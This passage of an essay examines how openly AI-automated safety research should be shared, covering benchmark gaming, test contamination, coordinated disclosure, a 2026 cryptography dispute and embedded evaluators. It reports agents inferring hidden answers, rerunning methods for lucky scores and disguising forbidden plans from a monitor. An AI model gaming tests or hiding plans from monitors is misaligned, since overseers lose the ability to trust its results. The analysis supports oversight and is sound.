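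Outside reviewers with a different background could help a great deal. Suppose one catches half of the errors of either kind. She would have found 50 of the original 100, fewer than the raters, but after the agents are trained she finds 21 of the remaining 42, more than twice as many as the raters do. She keeps this advantage only while her judgements are not used in training. If the developer also rewards agents for satisfying her, they will learn to avoid the errors she notices and keep making the others. Outsiders who learned the field from the same teachers as the insiders may not have this advantage at all.

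Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test may see the name and realise it is being tested. Wen, Qiu and colleagues list real cases from the April study in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Some agents worked out the hidden answers by submitting both possible labels for a question and seeing which one raised their score. On coding problems, an agent sorted the solutions by which AI model had written them, because some models were right more often. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others.

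A large and varied public, like the hunters in a bug bounty, is more likely to include someone who thinks of an odd possibility. But extra readers help less if none of them recognises the mistake. In the code-review experiment, most volunteers missed the unchecked quantity even after a warning. Outsiders may therefore help most by describing strange mistakes they have seen in their own work with agents. Once someone has explained the trick with the two labels, any competent reviewer can check for it.

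Safety research done by AI is also hard to check because agents that share weights, data and training tend to produce similar work. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed against sycophancy used the same published technique. When five agents started from five different human ideas, their methods became no more varied within about 20 attempts than those of a team that had started from one. The checking was not independent either, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it for cheating, and another Claude model ran and graded the final audits. AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so a mistake could pass through all these stages.

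Adding more outsiders would not solve this if they read the same results and accept the same assumptions. In the example of the ten tests, the risk would stay at 5% even if a thousand readers confirmed that each test had been done properly. One outsider who questioned the assumption that the system didn't know it was being tested, and found a way to check, could do more than all of them. People from other fields may be more likely to question such an assumption, but they may lack the knowledge to follow it up.

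The volume of AI-produced research makes it harder to check. The August study alone produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. A reviewer who spent four hours on each would need more than three years of full-time work. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to hurry under this pressure and so miss more errors. Reviewers could trust all AI-produced research less, which would protect them from overconfidence but waste much of the good work.

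A crowd could supply the hours if people were willing to read such papers, but volunteers have rarely reviewed ordinary scientific papers. If each of 1,601 readers checks one paper, nobody compares the papers with each other, and there are about 1.3 million pairs that might share a hidden assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could review the few studies thoroughly, but they would still have to trust that the condensed version preserved any flaws in the original.

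Finally, the case for a future system's safety may rest on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use concepts no human has learned. Openness can help if a few people in the world understand an argument and the developer doesn't know who they are, but not if no one understands it. Wen and colleagues found that they could still understand the agents' ideas in April, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

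### Can benchmarks avoid the problem?

Chen and colleagues cite these worries and reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate. An objective benchmark determines whether a fix works, so an agent gains nothing by persuading a fallible human judge. The agents also never saw the test questions, and the withheld benchmarks gave some protection against methods that worked only on the tests the agents had optimised for. This is a good reply if the question is only whether a method raises a particular score.

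Someone must still judge whether the score measures safety. *Automation collapse*, an essay on methods that AI systems invent and people check only by experiment, argues that such checking leaves humans the hardest part of the work, which is finding a reason to believe that an unsafe system would fail the tests. That reason deserves as much scrutiny as the safety argument for a method people designed themselves.

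The August study contains several examples of how much depends on this judgement. In one trial, Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a related one, and it made results on another worse. It also closed 69% on the benchmark that the researchers normally withheld to test for this failure, so anyone who relied on that test alone would have thought the method worked generally.

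Deception is another reason for caution, because the benchmarks showed much more improvement than an audit did. Chen and colleagues audited models with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents situations meant to provoke misbehaviour and then grades the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The method that had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks improved the audit grade from 7.5 to 5.7, little more than a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well. The two measures agreed much better on prompt injection, where the audit grade improved from 8.7 to 2.1. The audit is also a proxy, so the disagreement over deception doesn't show which measure is more accurate.

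A score can also rise for a bad reason. When agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten kinds of harm at once, their best acceptable version closed about 22% of the gap. Another version closed 48% but refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this problem and added a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the run's 73 rejections.

Anthropic reported that the fixes in the main study did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These models still passed the check on general abilities because it had so few test questions that it could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

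Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The withheld tests were also narrow by design. The deception test measured whether a model lies under pressure, as the agents' own benchmarks did, but not whether it lies when instructed to.

Scoring by benchmark reduces the reviewers' work, because they can examine a few dozen benchmarks instead of 1,601 methods and ask how a dangerous model might pass each one. This works as long as people choose the benchmarks. But Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relies on it.

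## Reasons to keep some safety research closed

Reviewers have to read a benchmark's questions to learn how a dangerous model might pass it. But if the developer publishes the questions, companies may train later models on them, because they use internet text as training data. Developers have several other reasons to keep parts of their safety research closed, and each applies to different material.

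### Tests that models can learn

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 400-question test without having seen them, but 100 of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 280 out of 400, or 70%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that memorized answers added ten percentage points.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with more than a thousand new problems written to match a popular public set. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

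A model may also learn what a safety test looks like from published research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes an early version that sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from the company's earlier experiments. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments, and the transcripts had ended up in the training data.

Test material posted online can end up in a model's training data and make its later scores unreliable. This is a strong reason to withhold the questions, answers and transcripts of tests still in use, but it hardly applies to a description of what a test measures, how the developer scores it, or how the model did. People can also read the questions without causing this problem, as long as they don't post them online. Some researchers publish their tests with a "canary", an odd string of characters that developers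 can use to filter the files out of training data. This works only if every developer filters and nobody copies the questions without the string.

When a developer keeps test questions secret, outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. The developer can limit this problem by publishing each test after retiring it, although new models may still learn from old tests what similar tests look like.

### Methods that make models more capable

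Techniques that get a model to do what people want usually also make it more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to train models to follow instructions, a method that came partly out of safety research. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Publishing such a method also helps competitors build better products, and perhaps more dangerous ones.

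This worry led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, to keep most of its results private by default. *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), by MIRI's executive director Nate Soares, said that most results would stay inside the institute unless there was an explicit decision to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen in the debate about openness. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online before review.

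Soares's main argument was that nobody can predict what a basic insight will lead to. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, makes calculations safer but can't make them faster, so he thought alignment results of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. If a theory of alignment turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it might speed up the building of dangerous systems, and it could take many years to find out which kind of result one had. MIRI accepted that this worry matters less if very powerful AI is close, since new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it.

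There were also practical reasons to keep research closed. Researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that many of them would benefit from half-formed ideas. He expected closed research to have substantial drawbacks: less scientific feedback from outside, more trouble recruiting, and donors who could not tell whether the work deserved support.

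Critics in the alignment community focused on the loss of feedback. If a group says its best ideas are too dangerous to show, nobody can tell whether it has important secrets or has found nothing, and the group itself may not notice that it is on the wrong track. One reply was that few outsiders had engaged closely with MIRI's work even when it was public. That is plausible, given how rarely volunteers review anything, but it's a weak defence because the policy also shut out the few who had engaged.

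In its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 and kept mostly private had largely failed, meaning that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort. This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since the work was speculative and most speculative research fails even when it is done openly. But other researchers can't see which ideas MIRI tried or why it gave them up, so they may repeat them. They also can't check whether any of the withheld results would have helped someone build a more capable system.

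The worry about capabilities is therefore a serious reason to withhold particular methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold everything by default. Under MIRI's rule, a harmless result stayed closed until somebody made a case for releasing it. The rule also set no date for reviewing whether a result should stay closed.

### Findings that help attackers

Some safety research findings include instructions an attacker could follow directly, such as the text of a working jailbreak or a model's detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons. Software security researchers have long dealt with this kind of material and have developed a way to keep it secret only temporarily.

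In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to whoever can repair it, sets a deadline, and publishes the details after the repair or when the deadline expires. The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2019) gives the maker 90 days. Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 March:

- If the maker releases a repair on 10 April, Project Zero publishes the details on 10 May, which gives users 30 days to install it.
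- If there is no repair by 30 May, Project Zero publishes anyway.
- If the maker promises a repair within 14 days of 30 May, Project Zero waits for it and publishes by 29 June at the latest.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. Among other organisations, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers, allows 120.

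Google's researchers previously let makers choose when a flaw was published, which Google calls coordinated disclosure. Makers took more than six months to repair many flaws and never repaired others. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero handled between February 2015 and July 2025, makers repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the next 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a repair. Google is judging its own policy here, and makers may have become faster for other reasons, but a maker who knows when a flaw will be published has an obvious reason to repair it quickly.

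Software makers have not always liked Project Zero's practice of publishing flaws after a deadline. It published unrepaired flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products after both companies missed the deadline, and Google added the 14-day extension after the controversy, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In one case, the company's regular monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

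Supporters of full disclosure want every flaw published at once, so that users can protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and the maker cannot ignore the problem. But attackers would also learn of the flaw before a repair existed. Google Project Zero replies that the few unrepaired flaws it discloses do little harm, because attackers need considerable skill to turn a report into a working attack, and those with that skill can usually find flaws of their own. This argument supports publishing a few flaws after a missed deadline more than it supports publishing all of them on the first day, when makers would have repaired about 85% of them within 90 days.

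Keeping a flaw secret for a long time is also dangerous, since somebody else may find it. At the rate of 13% a year estimated earlier for OpenSSL, the chance that another person finds a given flaw is 3.5% within 90 days and 35% within three years. AI tools have probably raised these figures, as the duplicate reports of OpenSSL's June 2026 flaws suggest, so even 90 days may now be too long for some software.

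Project Zero also tells the public when it is keeping details of a flaw secret and when the secrecy will end. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team states within about a week of each report which product has a flaw, when it reported the flaw and when the deadline expires. Attackers learn very little from this, because all complex software has flaws.

Much of this would work for AI safety research. A developer can change its safeguards to block a jailbreak and then publish the jailbreak. But a deadline for publishing makes sense only if someone can remove the danger by then. Nobody can repair a model whose weights (the trained numbers it runs on) are already on thousands of private computers, and once people know how to build a more capable system, no update can undo that.

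### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Flaws in the mathematics behind encryption are also slow to repair. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found with its AI, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on an earlier attack against a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to hide them.

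Publication also let others check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. Checking a modest speed-up, like the AES result, takes much more expert attention.

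By December the companies had more sensitive findings. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

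The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not mention a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

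*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported the following day that the government had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. In a Reuters report of 7 December, two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and one of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. The NSA was also considering a rule requiring people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and another giving the agency the first look at significant findings. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be binding.

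Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, since people need time to assess and repair those systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she wants the research itself to continue at full speed. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers.

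The best argument against her is that a company may fail to keep a finding secret. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. A pause would prevent the theft of discoveries that haven't been made yet, but this protects the public only if rivals are unlikely to make them on their own. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the vulnerable encryption in their own systems by mid-2027, nearly seven months after their statement, and much of the internet will take longer. If the estimates are right, a pause would delay defenders without keeping the weaknesses hidden until the encryption is replaced.

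Keeping the details secret is easier to defend, because users can follow the security advice without knowing how an attack works. The government and the companies recommend switching to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the new weaknesses don't affect the official standards for it.

Organisations that use encryption need to know which algorithms to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes people piecing together an answer from rumours. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that both main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one widely used standard, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean only that an attack takes fewer steps than it should. Soghoian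 fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and take important systems down. Naming the affected algorithms without the method would have spared people some of this guesswork, but it would also have told attackers where to look.

### Company secrets and users' conversations

Developers also want to protect commercial information, such as training methods, the cost of a training run and plans for new products, but this is a weak reason to withhold a safety result. Companies would invest less in research if rivals could copy all of it, and a developer that had to publish everything might avoid looking for problems with its models. But people who could be harmed by a model have an interest in knowing that it deceived its testers, and a rival gains little from knowing this. If a result reveals something valuable, such as the amount of computing power used, the developer can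 usually remove that detail and publish the rest.

Users' conversations need more protection. Researchers study them to learn how people misuse a model and how it behaves outside tests, but they may contain medical problems, legal disputes or confidential work. Removing names isn't enough. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters soon identified one of the users, a widow in Georgia, from her searches.

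Only users can waive the confidentiality of their conversations, so a developer can't decide to publish them, and a 90-day deadline for releasing them would make no sense. But the confidentiality covers only the conversations and anything that could identify a person. A developer can still report how often its model gave dangerous advice and how it counted those cases.

### Who can tell whom a secret protects

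Withholding research can protect both the public and the company that withholds it. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Faster development elsewhere might be dangerous, and it would also increase competition for Anthropic.

Outsiders can look for signs of whether security or self-interest is the stronger motive for secrecy. Publishing a working attack can help attackers, but publishing the share of safety tests a model failed usually can't, so a company that cites security for withholding both deserves suspicion. So does a company that publishes detailed results when they are good but calls them too sensitive when they are bad. If a company announces what kind of material it is withholding and until when, others can check whether it keeps to those terms. None of these signs is conclusive, because a company with a good reason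 for secrecy may be unable to explain it without revealing the secret.

Someone can properly judge a reason for withholding research only if they have read the withheld material, understand it, have nothing to gain from hiding it, and are free to disagree in public. Hardly anyone met all four conditions in the cryptography dispute. The companies have commercial interests. The NSA has the expertise, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and may want to use a weakness that it advises others to repair. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the agency had known about Heartbleed for two years and exploited it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders could not determine who was right. As Soghoian understands it, the independent experts who know what the companies found have promised to keep quiet. They would risk losing access if they spoke.

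The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Daniel argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the procedure has to change because AI will uncover many more flaws.

METR was in a better position with Anthropic's evidence, because it had read the material and could say publicly what kind of evidence was missing. Readers still had to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone.

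## Which parts could be opened, and to whom

An automated safety project produces a paper, code, data, the agents' logs and other material. The developer can decide separately who sees each of these, and can show a few vetted outsiders what it doesn't want to publish. The table lists suggested readers for each part of a project that studies a company's own commercial model.

| Product | Errors a reader could find with it | Main risk of publishing it | Suitable readers |
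|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Contradictions, unfair comparisons, conclusions that go beyond the results | Very little, unless it explains a dangerous method | Public |
| Code | Wrong formulas, faulty scoring, methods that differ from the description | Gives rivals a training method | Public for analysis and scoring, vetted outsiders for the company's training system |
| Training data | Test questions mixed in, wrong labels | Exposes personal information or dangerous material | Public if artificial and harmless, otherwise vetted outsiders |
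| Prompts and agent logs | Cheating, lucky repeats, hints that steered the agents | Reveals how the monitors work, and later models may train on the logs | Vetted outsiders, with a screened sample for the public |
| Failed runs | Selective reporting | Saves rivals some dead ends | Public, as a list of attempts and scores |
| Evaluation sets | Wrong answers, ambiguous questions, tests that are too narrow | Later models may learn the answers | Vetted outsiders while in use, public after retirement |
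| Model weights | Misbehaviour that the developer's tests missed | Anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it | Insiders, and vetted outsiders on the company's machines |
| Overall safety assessment | Overconfidence, assumptions that several tests share | Points attackers to weak safeguards | Public with short redactions, vetted outsiders in full |

The paper is worth publishing even if the developer withholds everything else. Readers of Anthropic's August study could tell from the printed averages alone that most of the human proposals against deception had failed.

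Readers who have the code can check whether the agents did what their paper describes. Anthropic left this check to a copy of the model that had done the research. An outsider could repeat it with another company's model, which might find different discrepancies.

Some kinds of cheating show up only in the logs. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had run the same method again to try to get a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the code, because it had not changed. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Publishing such logs in full would help the public understand how agents cheat, but future training data would then include a record of which disguises the monitors detected.

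The list of failed runs matters because the best of many scores is usually too high. Suppose agents try 150 methods that are all equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top score will be about 8 points too high on average. A reader who sees only the top score can't tell how much of its lead is luck, but she can estimate this from all 150 scores. Sharing the scores also reveals much less than sharing 150 working programs.

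The overall safety assessment is the hardest part to check on its own. If it lists only the ten tests a model passed, readers can't see that all ten results depend on the model not knowing it was being tested. A developer could publish the assumptions behind each test while keeping the questions secret, and people from other fields could then say which assumptions they doubt.

### What Anthropic released in 2026

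Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers were fairly open by industry standards, partly because most of the experiments used small models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic published the code and datasets for the April study. The August paper names its models and benchmarks, gives the rules for grading the audits, and reproduces several of the short papers in which agents or people described a method.

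| Claim | What an outsider would need | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| April: the agents' best method scores 0.97 on chat tasks | The published code and data, and two open models | Yes |
| April: the method brings no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | The model's weights and Anthropic's training system | No |
| August: the best methods reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models | Open models, public benchmarks, and the code or a full description of each method | Mostly, but Anthropic used a private selection of test questions |
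| August: the methods also improve audit grades | The same, plus the Petri tool and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and judge | Approximately, because the auditor invents new situations |
| August: 2.4% of attempts involved cheating, none of them a reported winner | The agents' full logs | Only with the logs |
| August: Claude Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's own alignment training of Claude Opus 4.8 | An early, unreleased version of Opus 4.8 | No |

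Rerunning the small experiments would take little computing time. Each method in the August study trains for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so somebody could train the ten winners three times each in about 15 hours. Training all 1,601 would take about 800 hours, plus the time to score them. Repeating the search is affordable. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 per type of misbehaviour, excluding the processors.

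The private selection of test questions isn't a serious obstacle, because outsiders can draw a new sample from the same public benchmarks. This would expose any method that works only on Anthropic's sample. Outsiders could also use more questions. Anthropic used only 200 to 300 for each test of general abilities, and four times as many would halve the smallest drop the check can detect.

The two experiments on Anthropic's commercial models are the most relevant to the safety of systems that people use, but outsiders can't rerun either of them. The April result was disappointing, so Anthropic had little reason to invent it. The August result was favourable and depends on a version of Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has, so it is a good candidate for vetted outsiders to check inside the company.

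### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside an AI company. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the usual outside test, shortly before a model's release, comes too late because the model may already have done harm while the developer was using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. Apollo Research wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but its argument doesn't depend on who does them.

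On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, which had been reviewing its risk reports. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive material.

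Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. Two evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than a third, METR, and more limited rights to publish.

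OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject:

- Apollo Research: whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR: misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitors meant to catch such behaviour.
- Transluce: how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
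- Goodfire: what happens inside a model during training.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, details the conditions of its access. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and OpenAI's written safety arguments. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

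Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI reads it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because the most capable models are often internal for months, and people outside would learn of a problem only if it also appeared in a released model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

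Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will write two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so.

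That last right is part of what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", the freedom to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. Such explanations reveal none of the developer's secrets, and they help readers judge how far to trust a conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, but points out that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

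### What inside access has produced

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic is the most substantial public result so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

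METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. One input was an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

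Readers can see how wide these ranges are, but they cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on two, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Additional reviewers with different assumptions would have been especially useful here.

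The British House of Commons committee on business and trade asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. If a parliamentary committee can't see the evidence even in private, the group of vetted outsiders who can is very small.

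Inside access doesn't always lead to so much secrecy. In the spring, METR examined the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. A competitor could use evidence about what makes research faster to speed up its own work, but would gain little from evidence that a monitor missed some misbehaviour.

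METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

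METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The private estimate was 1.97, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, so its difference from 2 was not meaningful. The distinction still mattered because two was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Even an expert outside reader could not have known from the public text how close the private estimate was to that threshold.

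Once METR had published, people outside the project could build on its argument. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted text. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filing doesn't show that Cotra's post or METR's report caused the change, since Anthropic had already written that it might imminently meet the threshold.

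METR had found problems in other reviews too. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, and published a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, which would have been impossible without access, and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities.

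### Who appoints, pays and can silence the reviewers

All these evaluators work at the invitation of the company they evaluate. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but OpenAI could also use its approval right to keep out a reviewer who is likely to be difficult.

Money is less of a problem for METR and Transluce than for company auditors, whose clients pay them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment apart from free use of the company's models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing power, devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and says Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's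 own researchers.

Evaluators can also depend on a company without being paid by it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is socially too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them.

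METR publicly questioned the wording of the August report and criticised the one from February, which is evidence that it does not merely approve what Anthropic writes. But it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, so neither review threatened a product. Telling Anthropic that 1.97 is roughly two is easier than telling it not to release a model worth billions of dollars. Nobody will know how well the arrangement works in such a case until one arises.

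Taking decisions away from the developers may be a better remedy than excluding everyone with ties to them, which would rule out many of the people who understand the work. An outside body could appoint the evaluators for a fixed term that no developer could cut short, and pay them from a levy on all developers. Someone other than the developer could rule on disputed redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI.

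Thieves also target outsiders who hold confidential material. METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a lot of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and called both incidents near misses. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking something important, the yearly chance of a leak is about 3% with six people and 39% with a hundred.

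### Untested designs

Several other arrangements would let outsiders check research even if only part of it is published. They have precedents in other fields, but nobody knows how well they would work for safety research done by AI.

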